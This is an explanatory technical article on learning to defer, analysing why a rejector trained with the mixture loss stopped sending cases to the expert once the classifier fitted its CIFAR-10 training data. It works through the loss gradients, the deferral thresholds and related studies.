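# Why a learned deferral rule can stop deferring once the classifier fits its training data

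## Learning to defer: classifier, expert and rejector

Learning to defer is a way to build a prediction system that can pass some cases to an outside expert, often a human. Developers train a classifier, which predicts the answer, together with a rejector, which decides case by case whether the classifier or the expert will answer. Once the classifier fits its training data almost perfectly, no expert can look better on those data, so a rejector that learns from them can stop deferring altogether, even where the expert would do better on new cases. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) reports this failure in an image-recognition experiment.

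### The parties and the system's loss

Suppose a hospital wants a model that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays and has a radiologist available for some of the films. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) use this example in *Who Should Predict?* to motivate learning to defer. The classifier, h, takes a film x and returns a label, either pneumonia or no pneumonia. The radiologist is the expert, and her reading of the film is m. The rejector, r, also takes the film and returns 0 if the classifier should answer or 1 if the radiologist should. Only one of the two answers for each film, and the classifier does not advise the radiologist. Mozannar and colleagues favour this arrangement because people who receive a model's output as a second opinion tend to rely on it too much when it is wrong.

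Each training example has three parts: the film, the true label y, and the radiologist's reading m. The label and the reading are separate even when both come from doctors. The label might be the consensus of three or more radiologists, while m is the opinion of one colleague who had no part in it. Such data are expensive because somebody has to collect both.

The expert is fixed, meaning that training can change the classifier and the rejector but not the radiologist. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, treat the expert as an unknown black box. The radiologist may also have information that the film does not contain, such as the patient's history. The mathematics also allows the expert to be another model, as in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026). Treating human experts as fixed is a simplification. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning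 to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a mammography study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning.

Rejection learning, an older approach, lets a classifier abstain for a fixed penalty. Madras and colleagues replaced that penalty with the expert's loss on each case, which makes rejection learning the special case where the expert is equally good at every case. Their example is a melanoma detector that does badly on non-pigmented tumours. A rejection learner would pass those cases to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the detector should answer despite its low confidence.

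What the hospital cares about is how often the final answer is wrong, whoever gave it. Write 1{…} for a quantity that equals 1 when the statement in the braces is true and 0 when it is false, and E for the average over all the films the system might meet. The system's 0-1 loss is then

L(h, r) = E[ 1{r(x) = 0} · 1{h(x) ≠ y} + 1{r(x) = 1} · 1{m ≠ y} ]

Exactly one of the two terms in the loss applies to each film. If the classifier keeps 700 of 1,000 films and gets 35 wrong, and the radiologist reads the other 300 and gets 24 wrong, the loss is 59 in 1,000, or 5.9%, and the system accuracy is 94.1%. The loss does not count mistakes the radiologist would have made on the 700 films she never saw. Some versions add a penalty for using her time.

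### The best possible rule

If the true probabilities were known, choosing who answers would be easy. On a given film the classifier can do no better than name the most probable label, so its chance of being right is the largest of the label probabilities. The radiologist's chance of being right is the probability that her reading matches the label on films like this one. Each film adds its own share to the system's loss, so picking the better of the two on every film separately also gives the lowest total. Mozannar and Sontag state the result as a rule:

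defer when P(m = y | x) ≥ max over labels k of P(y = k | x)

When the classifier and the expert are tied, deferring doesn't change the expected error. Mozannar and Sontag send ties to the expert, while *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) leaves them with the classifier.

One of the simulated radiologists in Mozannar and Sontag's chest X-ray experiments is always right when the film shows support devices, such as tubes or pacemakers, and right 70% of the time otherwise. The rationale is that the radiologist may know the medical history of a patient with such devices. Suppose the classifier's best label has a probability of 0.85 on every film. Deferring then cuts the chance of error from 15% to zero on a film that shows a support device, but doubles it to 30% on a film that doesn't. The system should therefore defer only on the first film, even though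 the classifier is equally confident about both.

If 40% of films show support devices, this radiologist is right on 82% of films overall, compared with 85% for the classifier and 91% for the combined system. So an expert who is less accurate than the classifier on average can still be worth consulting.

The rule uses true probabilities, meaning frequencies among all patients whose films look like this one. Nobody knows these, so a network estimates them, and its estimates for films it has trained on can be far too confident. The same caution applies to a "post-hoc" rejector, which developers train after freezing a finished classifier. The best rule in that case compares the classifier's expected loss with the expert's, and expected loss again means loss on cases in general.

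### A loss that training can use

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. The training program computes how the loss would change if each of the network's weights moved slightly, then moves all of them in the direction that lowers the loss. An error count is of little use as the loss because it has no slope to follow. A tiny change in the weights usually leaves every answer, and therefore the count, unchanged, and when an answer does change, the count jumps.

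There is also no known shortcut around this difficulty. Mozannar and colleagues studied the simplest version of the problem, where the classifier and the rejector each draw one straight boundary through the data and some such pair makes no errors. They proved that no efficient algorithm can be sure of finding a pair even slightly better than a coin toss, unless NP and RP, two classes of computational problems that most theorists believe to be different, are the same. Without the expert, finding a single error-free straight boundary is easy.

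Practitioners therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth function that stands in for the error count. Theorists call a surrogate consistent if minimising it, with unlimited data and no restriction on the functions, recovers the best possible rule. The surrogate that matters most for the collapse is the one Madras and colleagues proposed, the mixture loss. For a single case it is

(1 − s) · ℓ(y, h(x)) + s · ℓ(y, m)

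Here s is the probability of deferring, which the rejector now outputs instead of a yes or no. (Madras and colleagues write it as π.) The loss ℓ measures how bad an answer is. During training, s can take any value between 0 and 1. In use, the system defers when s exceeds 0.5.

The usual choice for ℓ is cross-entropy, or log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the true label. If the film shows pneumonia and the classifier gave pneumonia a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.11 at a probability of 0.9 and to 0.01 at 0.99, and it reaches zero only at complete certainty. A confident mistake produces a large loss, such as 2.30 when the true label gets a probability of 0.1. Cross-entropy therefore distinguishes between answers that an error count treats as equal. With two labels, probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 for the right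 one both count as correct, but the loss at 0.51 is more than 60 times the loss at 0.99.

In the original version, the expert supplies a probability, and the expert's term uses the same logarithm. A radiologist who only writes "pneumonia" gives no probability, so her term requires a convention. In one version, Mozannar and Sontag assign a loss of 1 to a wrong reading and 0 to a right one.

With that convention, if a training film shows pneumonia and the classifier gives pneumonia a probability of 0.7, the classifier's loss is 0.36. If the radiologist read the film correctly, the mixture loss is 0.29 at s = 0.2 and 0.07 at s = 0.8, so training pushes s up. If she misread it, the mixture loss is 0.49 at s = 0.2 and 0.87 at s = 0.8, so training pushes s down. For each film the mixture loss is linear in s, so it is lowest at s = 1 when the radiologist's loss is smaller and at s = 0 when the classifier's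 is. The rejector receives only the film, without the label or her reading, so it can learn only which of the two has the smaller average loss on training films that look alike.

### Fitting the training set

All of these losses are averages over the training set, but the hospital wants a low loss on future patients. To estimate that loss, developers choose the network's parameters using one part of the labelled data and set the rest aside until training is over. Notes from the University of Cambridge define the holdout loss as the average loss on the part set aside. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, call the difference between a classifier's error on its training sample and its error on fresh cases the generalization gap.

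Modern networks can be much more accurate on their training data than on new data. Training goes through the whole training set many times, and each complete pass is called an epoch. After enough epochs, a large network often gets every training example right, which statisticians call interpolation. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed that such a network can still misclassify many new images. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images. A small version of the Inception network, with about 1.65 million adjustable parameters, reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 85.75% on the test images. A simpler fully connected network also reached 100% on the training images, but only 52.39% on the test images.

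Then they replaced the training labels with random ones, so the labels had no relation to the images. The Inception network again reached 100% accuracy on the training set, this time by memorising the label of each image. Its test accuracy was 9.78%, about what guessing among ten classes would give.

A classifier can fit its training data perfectly and still do well on new cases. With the usual training aids, the same network fitted its training set completely and got 89.05% of the test images right. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe at length how theorists have struggled to explain why such networks do so well. But zero training error is compatible with error rates of 11%, 48% or 90% on new cases, so a rejector cannot use it to distinguish a good classifier from a bad one, let alone to find where a good one is weak.

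The training loss keeps falling after the training error reaches zero. When the classifier first labels every training film correctly, it may still give some true labels a probability of only 0.6, for a loss of 0.51 each. Further epochs raise those probabilities towards 1, and the average cross-entropy falls towards zero. Zhang and colleagues saw several networks reach zero training loss on CIFAR-10 even with random labels.

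More training data cannot close all of the gap between a classifier's error rates on training films and on new ones, as Sterkenburg and colleagues point out. Suppose even the best possible classifier would misdiagnose 10% of patients, because people with practically identical films can have different diagnoses. A network that has memorised its training films makes no errors on them, but it must err on at least 10% of new films. A radiologist who knows the patient's history may well help with the films that even the best classifier would get wrong.

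### Coverage and deferral rate

Coverage is the share of cases that the classifier keeps, and the deferral rate is the remaining share, which goes to the expert. Mozannar and Sontag and Mou and colleagues all use coverage this way. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (2024) also does, and uses "target coverage" for the minimum share of cases the machine must handle.

The meaning of "coverage" varies, though, even within a single paper. *Who Should Predict?* has a "coverage constraint" that caps the share of cases going to the human, but in its experiments coverage is the classifier's share. A reader who confuses the two will think that a collapsed rejector sends every case to the human. In fact, when the rejector collapses, the classifier's coverage rises to 100% and the expert's share falls to zero. *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports zero coverage, where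 the human gets every case, for systems with a very low deferral cost.

Full coverage is a fault only if deferring on some held-out cases would have lowered the system's error. Deferring does lower the error in the support-device example, where the best rule has 60% coverage and 91% accuracy. A rejector that stopped deferring would reduce the hospital's accuracy to the classifier's 85%.

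## The CIFAR-10 experiment in which deferral stopped

Mozannar and Sontag appear to have published the earliest description of the collapse, in June 2020. It is a minor part of their paper, which mainly presents a new surrogate loss for learning to defer. They compared the new loss with older methods, including the mixture loss, on CIFAR-10, the same photographs that Zhang and colleagues used. They explain the mixture loss's failure in two sentences of the main text, but most of the evidence on how the deferral disappeared is in about a page of an appendix on implementation.

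### The classifier and the simulated expert

The classifier was a 28-layer WideResNet, a standard image-recognition network, trained on the full training set and tested on another 10,000 images. With careful tuning and data augmentation (training on randomly cropped or flipped copies of the images), such networks can reach 96.2% test accuracy. Mozannar and Sontag used a smaller network and no augmentation because they wanted to compare ways of deferring rather than maximize accuracy. Trained without an expert, their network classified 90.47% of the test images correctly. In all the CIFAR-10 experiments, the network trained for 200 epochs, by which point it fitted its training set perfectly.

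The simulated expert has one adjustable setting, k. If an image belongs to one of the first k classes, the expert always names the right class. Otherwise it picks one of the ten classes at random, so it is right 10% of the time. At k = 5 the expert is right on only 55% of images, but it is still worth consulting because it is always right on five of the ten classes.

A rejector has to recognise those classes from the photograph, which is not easy. Another method in the comparison trained a rejector to do only that, and at k = 5 its system reached 90.64%, hardly better than the classifier alone.

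The CIFAR-10 expert gives no probability, so the expert's term in the mixture loss again had to be set by convention. Mozannar and Sontag set the expert's loss to practically zero for a right answer and to 2.30 for a wrong one, which is the cross-entropy of a uniform prediction over ten classes. They had first tried to train a network to predict the expert's answers, but the expert's random guesses made the data too noisy.

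Madras and colleagues describe drawing a keep-or-defer decision at random for each training example, but their published code uses the rejector's probability directly, and so does Mozannar and Sontag's version for CIFAR-10. Mozannar and Sontag also kept the rejector from influencing the classifier during training, which the earlier paper had recommended as sometimes helpful. The classifier therefore learned from ordinary cross-entropy, as if there were no expert, while the rejector trained alongside it.

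### Accuracy with better and better experts

The table shows system accuracy on the test images, in percent. The figures for the expert alone follow from the definition of k, and the rest come from the 2020 paper's appendix. "New loss" is the surrogate loss that Mozannar and Sontag proposed, which treats deferring as an eleventh class. "Confidence" is an older method that trains a second network to predict whether the expert will be right, and defers when that network's confidence in the expert is higher than the classifier's confidence in its own answer.

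| k | Expert alone | Mixture loss | New loss | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 90.40 | 90.41 | 90.47 |
| 2 | 28 | 90.40 | 91.00 | 90.56 |
| 3 | 37 | 90.40 | 91.47 | 90.71 |
| 4 | 46 | 90.40 | 92.42 | 91.41 |
| 5 | 55 | 90.40 | 93.40 | 92.52 |
| 6 | 64 | 90.40 | 95.06 | 94.15 |
| 7 | 73 | 90.40 | 96.49 | 95.50 |
| 8 | 82 | 94.48 | 97.30 | 97.35 |
| 9 | 91 | 95.09 | 97.70 | 98.05 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

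From k = 1 to k = 7, the expert's accuracy rises from 19% to 73%, but the accuracy of the system trained with the mixture loss stays at 90.40%. Mozannar and Sontag report that this system almost never deferred. The constant accuracy is consistent with their report, because the classifier was trained without reference to the expert, and if it classifies practically every image itself, a better expert makes no difference.

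The accuracy lost by never deferring depends on k. At k = 1, the system trained with the new loss got only one more of the 10,000 test images right than the system that never deferred. The difference grows to 300 images at k = 5 and 609 at k = 7. At k = 5, the system trained with the new loss kept 71.35% of the test images and sent the rest to the expert, while the Confidence method kept 72.12%. Both used networks trained for the same 200 epochs, so a perfect fit to the training data did not end deferral under every method. Why the system trained with the new loss kept deferring is disputed.

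### The rise and fall of deferral at k = 8 and k = 9

The appendix shows that, with the mixture loss, the rejector sent some images to the expert in the early epochs, but coverage kept growing and reached 100% by the end of training. At k = 8 and k = 9, the best system came at around epoch 100, and by epoch 200 the rejector never deferred. These results contradict the table, according to which the mixture loss starts to work once the expert is good enough.

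Around epoch 100, with k = 8, the classifier kept 46.27% of the images and got 89.38% of them right. The expert answered the other 53.73% and got 98.81% right. Together that makes

0.4627 × 89.38% + 0.5373 × 98.81% = 94.45%

which matches the table's 94.48% apart from a small discrepancy. For k = 9, the coverage was 40.22%, with accuracies of 89.40% and 98.89%, and the same sum gives 95.07% against 95.09% in the table. So both entries describe the system halfway through training. The finished system had only its classifier to rely on, and the rows above put that classifier's accuracy at about 90.4%.

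The classifier's accuracy on all images rose by roughly four percentage points between epochs 100 and 200, from about 86%. Over the same period, the system's accuracy at k = 8 fell by about four points. At k = 9, the finished system was slightly less accurate than the expert alone, who is right on 91% of images.

By epoch 100, the rejector had learned not to defer most images from the two classes the expert doesn't know. At k = 8, it deferred 5,373 of every 10,000 images, and the expert got about 64 of those wrong. The expert can only guess on images from the two unknown classes and misses nine in ten of them, so only about 71 of the deferred images can have come from those classes. Since those classes contain 2,000 images, the rejector kept about 96% of them.

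The rejector was much worse at judging the classifier. The classifier's accuracy was 89.38% on the images it kept, only a little higher than its 86% on all images. With the new loss at k = 5, the classifier was right on 95.42% of the images it kept. Mozannar and Sontag concluded that the rejector was responding only to the expert's loss. They attributed the later collapse to the classifier's training loss going to zero while the expert's loss stayed the same. They suggested training the classifier and the rejector on different data as a possible fix, but did not try it.

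Judging by the 100% accuracy, deferral continued to the end only at k = 10. The expert at that setting has practically zero loss on every training image, so the classifier can never do noticeably better.

Mozannar and Sontag write elsewhere in the appendix that early stopping using validation data made no difference. That may be true for their own loss, but it can hardly be true for the mixture loss at k = 8, where stopping at epoch 100 would have improved the result by about four points.

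### Earlier experiments in which the mixture loss worked

Madras and colleagues had found that the mixture loss produced useful deferral on two datasets about people. COMPAS, which the news organisation ProPublica released, describes criminal defendants. The task is to use details such as age, sex, charge and prior record to predict who will reoffend while on bail. Heritage Health contains patients' lab tests, prescriptions and insurance claims, and the task is to predict whether a patient's score on the Charlson Index, which measures accompanying illnesses, is above zero. The training sets had 7,718 examples for COMPAS and 46,769 for Heritage Health.

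These experts were also simulated. Each was a second network that received information the classifier lacked. For COMPAS, this was whether the defendant had reoffended violently, and for Heritage Health, it was the patient's main group of conditions. With this information, the COMPAS expert had an error rate of 24%, compared with 29% for an ordinary classifier. On Heritage Health, the expert's error rate was 16% and the classifier's was 21%.

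In the test closest to the CIFAR-10 experiment, Madras and colleagues made the expert less accurate overall than the classifier by flipping its answers with a probability of 30% for younger defendants in COMPAS and male patients in Heritage Health. They trained the classifier and rejector together, whereas the published results for their other experts come from a simpler method that sets thresholds on a finished classifier's output. The best systems beat both the expert and the ordinary classifier on held-out data. They also deferred more often in the group where the expert was reliable. On COMPAS, accuracy kept improving until the expert handled about 40% of the cases.

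The classifiers in these experiments were tiny. The COMPAS network had 5 hidden units (the intermediate values computed between input and output), and the Heritage Health network had 20. A network with 5 hidden units is very unlikely to memorise thousands of defendants, and with an error rate near 29%, its loss stays well above zero. A classifier that is right 71% of the time and always gives its answer a probability of 0.71 has an average cross-entropy of about 0.60, so an expert who does better than that still looks better than the classifier on the training data.

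The studies also differed in when they stopped training. Madras and colleagues held out a fifth of their training data for validation and stopped after 50 consecutive epochs without a new minimum in validation loss, while the CIFAR-10 networks trained for all 200 epochs. Either the network size or the stopping point could explain why deferral continued in one study but not in the other.

Other differences between the two studies could also explain why deferral stopped on CIFAR-10. The earlier tasks had two labels and noisy outcomes, and the experts supplied probabilities. In the earlier work, the rejector could use both the case and the classifier's output, whereas the formula for the CIFAR-10 version gives it only the image. Madras and colleagues also tried many values of a penalty for deferring, so their results cover a range of deferral rates. Mozannar and Sontag found a parameter for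 this penalty in the earlier code but couldn't tell what it did, because the paper's description didn't match the code. Neither study tested these differences one at a time.

Another experiment in the 2020 paper offers a slightly closer comparison because the same people implemented the mixture loss. In each of 200 trials, Mozannar and Sontag generated 1,000 training points from two groups and gave the system an expert who was as good as possible on one of them. The classifier and the rejector were each limited to one straight boundary. On average, the new loss beat the Confidence method by 6.39 points and the mixture loss by 2.01. The mixture loss therefore beat Confidence by more than four points, which could hardly have happened without deferral. A single straight boundary usually cannot fit 1,000 overlapping points perfectly, so this result is consistent with the idea that the collapse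 requires a close fit. However, the data, the expert and the model all differed from those in the CIFAR-10 experiment.

### Later runs

The 2020 evidence for the collapse comes from one dataset and one family of artificial experts, whose mistakes divide more neatly by class than a real person's would. The mixture loss was also a reimplementation, and the accuracy figures include no measure of variation between runs. Mozannar and Sontag also tested their new loss on CIFAR-100, hate speech and chest X-rays, but they left the mixture loss out of those comparisons. An independent replication would therefore be valuable, and there seems to be no published one that tracks coverage from epoch to epoch.

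The closest test is a 2023 benchmark by Mozannar, Sontag and colleagues, which includes the mixture loss on CIFAR-10 with the same kind of expert. The classifier was a much simpler three-layer network, trained for 100 epochs. At k = 5 the mixture loss scored 55.0%, the lowest of seven methods. The other six scored between 62.1% and 79.5%.

This failure looks like the opposite of the collapse. An accuracy of 55% is exactly what the expert achieves alone at k = 5, so the system was probably deferring every image. The way Mozannar and colleagues chose the final version supports this reading. They measured system accuracy on validation data after each epoch and kept the best version. If the rejector had stopped deferring at any point, the system would have been as accurate as its classifier, and they would have chosen that version over the 55% one if its classifier exceeded 55%.

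Perhaps the classifier never became that good. The mixture loss weights the classifier's loss by 1 − s, so a rejector that defers everything early on leaves the classifier with almost nothing to learn from. Training the classifier independently, as in 2020, avoids this problem. Mozannar and colleagues attribute the method's poor record to a loss that is hard to optimise.

Their results on other data do not show a general loss of deferral either, although the table of scores omits coverage. On artificial data with straight boundaries, the mixture loss reached 99.2% accuracy. The labels in the expert's part of the data were random, with even odds, so no classifier could have scored that high without deferring. (This figure conflicts with the paper's text, which says that only its two new methods came close to zero error.) On CIFAR-10H, which adds human annotators' labels to CIFAR-10 images,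 the mixture loss scored 95.3%. The annotators score about the same by themselves, so this system may also have deferred nearly everything.

*Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) describes a system that never defers, but only in a proof that a related mixture loss by Hemmer and colleagues is inconsistent. The proof assumes one possible input, two possible labels and an expert who is always right. The system still keeps every case and always predicts the same label, so it is wrong whenever the other label is true. The example involves no training set, so it cannot show whether fitting one would make a working rejector stop deferring.

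## How a falling training loss removes the reason to defer

Mozannar and Sontag's explanation of the collapse is only a few sentences long. Set out in full, it has four premises:

1. Training moves the rejector towards whichever party has the lower loss on the training data.
2. The classifier's training loss goes to zero on every case, including those that the rejector defers.
3. The expert's average training loss does not go to zero.
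4. A low training loss is a poor guide to the classifier's error on new cases.

The first three premises are supposed to explain why deferral stops, and the fourth why stopping is a mistake. All four are at least roughly true of the CIFAR-10 experiment, but the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because the third premise is about an average and a rejector can defer some cases while keeping others.

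### How strongly each case affects the rejector

The first premise follows from the mixture loss. For each case, the rejector computes a score u. In Mozannar and Sontag's version, u is the network output for deferring minus the network output for keeping the case. The probability of deferring is s = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), and the system defers when u is positive, which means s is above 0.5.

Write ℓ_c for the classifier's loss on the case and ℓ_e for the expert's. The mixture loss is (1 − s) · ℓ_c + s · ℓ_e, and its slope with respect to s is ℓ_e − ℓ_c. The slope of s with respect to u is s(1 − s). Multiplying the two gives the gradient of the mixture loss in the rejector's score:

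s(1 − s) · (ℓ_e − ℓ_c)

Gradient descent moves u against the slope, so the score rises when the classifier has the larger loss and falls when the expert does, as the first premise requires. Each case moves the score in proportion to the difference between the two losses.

In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the expert's loss is practically zero for a right answer and log 10, or 2.303, for a wrong one. Suppose the classifier's loss on an image has fallen to 0.001, which means it gives the true label a probability of 0.999. If the expert is right about the image, the expert's loss minus the classifier's is −0.001, which is only a slight reason to defer. If the expert is wrong, the difference is 2.302. One expert mistake therefore counts against deferral about 2,300 times as much as one correct answer counts for it.

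The expert's mistakes come to outweigh its correct answers as the classifier's training loss falls. An untrained network that spreads its probability evenly over ten classes has a loss of 2.303, the same as the loss assigned to a mistaken expert, so at first the expert's mistakes don't count against deferring. When the classifier's loss is 0.5, a mistake counts nearly 4 times as much against deferring as a correct answer counts in favor of it. The ratio rises to 22 at a loss of 0.1 and 229 at 0.01. These figures depend on the loss that developers assign to a wrong answer from the expert. With a loss of 1, which Mozannar and Sontag use in another version of the mixture loss, the final ratio would be 99.

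### Why the classifier also fits the deferred cases

The second premise requires more than perfect accuracy on the training set, because a classifier can classify every image correctly and still have a substantial loss. Mozannar and Sontag report that the training loss went to zero but do not give the loss values.

The premise also covers the images that the rejector defers, and it is less obvious why the classifier would fit those. The mixture loss as written gives an image with s = 0.99 only 1% of its normal weight in the classifier's training. The classifier could therefore stay bad at such images, and there would still be a reason to defer them.

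Mozannar and Sontag's version removes this protection by blocking the gradient between the rejector and the classifier, so every image keeps its full weight. At k = 8, the rejector was deferring more than half of the images around epoch 100, but the classifier kept learning the labels of the deferred images along with the rest.

Mozannar and Sontag present the blocked gradient as a key detail of the original method. Madras and colleagues seem to have recommended something narrower. In their design, the rejector receives the classifier's prediction as an input, so training could distort the prediction just to change the decision to defer. They suggested blocking the gradient through that input so that the classifier would remain a good predictor on its own. This leaves the factor 1 − s in place, so the classifier would still learn less from the cases it defers.

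In *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021) trained the classifier only on the cases it keeps. Their procedure starts with a classifier for all cases. It ranks the training cases by the classifier's loss minus the human's and assigns the human those with the largest difference, up to a workload limit. The classifier then trains on the remaining cases, and the procedure ranks all the training cases again. After the last round, the procedure trains a separate rejector to reproduce the final split, because the ranking needs labels that new cases don't have.

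Okati and colleagues also proved a condition under which such specialisation helps. The best classifier for working alone is not the best one for working with a human if its loss has a non-zero average gradient over the cases that go to the human. Those cases then still affect the classifier's weights, at the expense of the cases it keeps. A classifier that has fitted every training case has almost no gradient on any of them, so this reason to specialise also disappears on the training set.

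The procedure of Okati and colleagues therefore probably needs to start before the classifier has memorised its data. Their ranking uses the same labels the classifier trains on, so if the first classifier already had near-zero loss everywhere, the ranking would depend on tiny differences between losses. The classifier would also have little left to unlearn on the cases it deferred.

### A rejector that cannot tell cases apart

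The third premise holds for every expert in the experiment except the one at k = 10. The expert is wrong on 90% of images from the classes it doesn't know, so its average loss is

2.303 × 0.9 × (1 − k/10)

This average matters most early in training, when the rejector has not yet learned to recognise the expert's classes. A rejector that gives every image the same score can only compare the classifier's average loss with the expert's. Training pushes it towards deferring every image while the classifier's average loss is higher, and towards keeping every image once it is lower. The table gives the thresholds at which the direction changes, which are derived from the loss values in the 2020 paper. Mozannar and Sontag did not calculate or measure these thresholds.

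| k | Expert's error rate | Classifier loss below which deferring no longer pays | Observed deferral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 1.87 | Almost none |
| 5 | 45% | 1.04 | Almost none |
| 7 | 27% | 0.62 | Almost none |
| 8 | 18% | 0.41 | Halfway through training, none at the end |
| 9 | 9% | 0.21 | Halfway through training, none at the end |
| 10 | 0% | 0 | Apparently to the end |

The classifier's training loss starts at about 2.3, above every threshold, and crosses them in order from the top of the table to the bottom. Deferral should therefore end earliest with the worst experts, later at k = 8 and k = 9, and never at k = 10. The observed order is the same, but an order with only three distinguishable groups is weak evidence, and without published training losses nobody can check whether deferral ended near the predicted values.

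The calculation also becomes less realistic as training goes on. By epoch 100, the rejector at k = 8 had learned to keep most of the images that the expert could only guess at. The expert's error rate on the test images it received was 1.19%, for an average loss of 2.303 × 0.0119, or 0.027. At k = 9, the average loss was 0.026. If the rejector never got better at sorting images, it would do best to stop deferring these images once the classifier's average loss on them fell below about 0.03. The threshold may have been even lower on the training images, because networks usually sort those better than new ones.

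### The missing step

A rejector that sorts images perfectly has no such threshold. For an image from a class the expert knows, the expert's loss is practically zero and the classifier's is 0.001, so deferring that image minimizes the mixture loss. At k = 5, a rule that deferred exactly the five known classes would have a lower training loss than one that never deferred. The four premises can therefore all be true while the best rule on the training set sends at least half of the images to the expert.

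Mozannar and Sontag seem to fill this gap with a remark that never deferring is the "easier decision" for the rejector. It is certainly simpler, since the rejector doesn't have to distinguish between images. Distinguishing between them also saves very little. At k = 5, deferring the known classes saves 0.001 on half of the images, or an average of 0.0005 per image. If the rejector mistakenly deferred just 13 of the 25,000 training images from the other five classes, the expert's wrong answers would on average cancel the whole saving.

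The gap exists only because the simulated expert is perfect on some classes, where its loss is zero. Madras and colleagues' experts supplied probabilities, and an expert who gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 has a loss of 0.010, ten times the classifier's 0.001. If the classifier's loss falls to 0.001 on every training case and no expert's loss is ever that low, never deferring gives the lowest possible mixture loss, and the argument holds as stated.

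The explanation is nearly valid for an expert who only names labels but makes occasional mistakes on every kind of case. In Mozannar and Sontag's experiments on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the simulated expert was right 94% of the time on the classes within its expertise. If they had used the mixture loss there under the CIFAR-10 convention, a wrong answer would have had a loss of 4.61, and the expert's average loss on those classes would have been 0.28. Once the classifier's loss fell well below 0.28, deferring could reduce the loss only if the rejector memorised which individual images the expert had got right. So the explanation works better for fallible experts, which presumably include all human ones, than for the expert in the experiment it was meant to explain.

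### What could have ended deferral on CIFAR-10

When the expert is right about an image, training on that image never lowers its deferral score, however small the classifier's loss becomes. But at k = 8 and k = 9, the rejector stopped deferring such images in the second half of training, so something other than their own losses must have lowered their scores.

The most likely cause is that all images share the rejector's weights. In the usual order of the CIFAR-10 classes, the two that the expert doesn't know at k = 8 are ships and trucks. When the expert misidentifies a truck, training changes the weights to lower that truck's score, which may also lower the scores of cars. Training on the cars counteracts this, but the effect weakens as the classifier's loss on them falls.

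Separating trucks from cars well may not be enough, even though a network that can memorise 50,000 labels should be able to do it. Suppose a truck has s = 0.001, so the rejector is almost certain to keep it, and a car has s = 0.5. If the classifier's loss is 0.001 on both and the expert is wrong about the truck, the gradient formula gives a push of 0.0023 for the truck, about nine times the 0.00025 for the car.

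The weakening push towards deferral from images the expert answered correctly could also explain why deferral did not recover. Mozannar and Sontag's training schedule made recovery harder by reducing the learning rate, the size of each training step, along a cosine curve. If the curve ended at zero, the rate at epoch 180 was about 2.4% of its starting value. By then the expert's correct answers had little effect on the gradient, and the gradient had little effect on the weights. But a weaker push towards deferral cannot by itself make a rejector stop deferring.

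The factor s(1 − s) could have a similar effect. It is 0.25 at s = 0.5 but only 0.0099 at s = 0.01, so a rejector that is almost certain to keep an image learns slowly from evidence that it should defer. This problem also occurs in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards for its actions. A policy assigns each action a probability, and the mixture loss treats deferring and keeping as two such actions. *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (Garg, Tosatto and colleagues, 2021) describes policies that become nearly certain to choose an inferior action, either because they started badly or because conditions changed after they had settled. Standard methods then need many updates to recover.

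Recovery takes longer when the advantage of deferring is smaller. Suppose a group of images has its own score, which gradient descent adjusts with a step size of 0.1. Moving from s = 0.01 to s = 0.5 takes roughly 2,200 steps if deferring has an advantage of 0.5, but 1.1 million if the advantage is 0.001. Steps in a real network would have different effects, but the ratio of 500 comes directly from the formula. The delay can be much worse in larger problems. According to *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (2026), escaping from an inferior action can take exponential time even when the gradients are exact.

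At least when rewards are fixed, saturation alone only delays convergence to the best action. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves that, in this case, the expected shortfall from the best action shrinks at least as fast as 1/t, where t is the number of steps. For two actions that start out equally likely, the bound is 20/t. With an advantage of 0.001, the shortfall can never exceed 0.001, so the bound is uninformative for the first 20,000 steps. In the deferral experiment, however, the advantage also shrank. If the classifier's loss halved at regular intervals, the total push towards deferral would be finite, and a rejector that started with a low enough s would never reach 0.5.

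Saturation could therefore explain the runs from k = 1 to k = 7. The average expert loss in those runs is high, so the rejector may have started keeping every image before it learned to recognise the expert's classes. Later updates may then have been too weak to change that. Saturation cannot explain how deferral ended at k = 8 and k = 9. If s was close to 1 for the deferred images at epoch 100, saturation would have helped keep it there.

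*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experimental test. The system received a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error, and a value c in between for choosing a safe fallback. In one experiment, a small network could either find its way through a maze or retreat to an easily reached safe square. With c at 0.3 or above, the network trained with a standard method quickly learned to retreat every time. At 0.2 it solved some mazes but soon stopped improving, and at 0.1 the probability of retreating fell towards zero.

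Arora and colleagues proved that the gradient shrinks in proportion to the probability left on the other outcomes, just as s(1 − s) does. Adding a reward for keeping the choice random didn't help. When they replaced the expected reward with a weighted sum of logarithms, whose gradient does not vanish when the system almost always retreats or fails, the network learned to use both options. This is good evidence that saturation can keep a system stuck on one choice. But the value of the fallback did not change during training, and the serious failure was retreating too often. The maze experiment also had no classifier memorising labels, so it cannot show how much saturation contributed on CIFAR-10.

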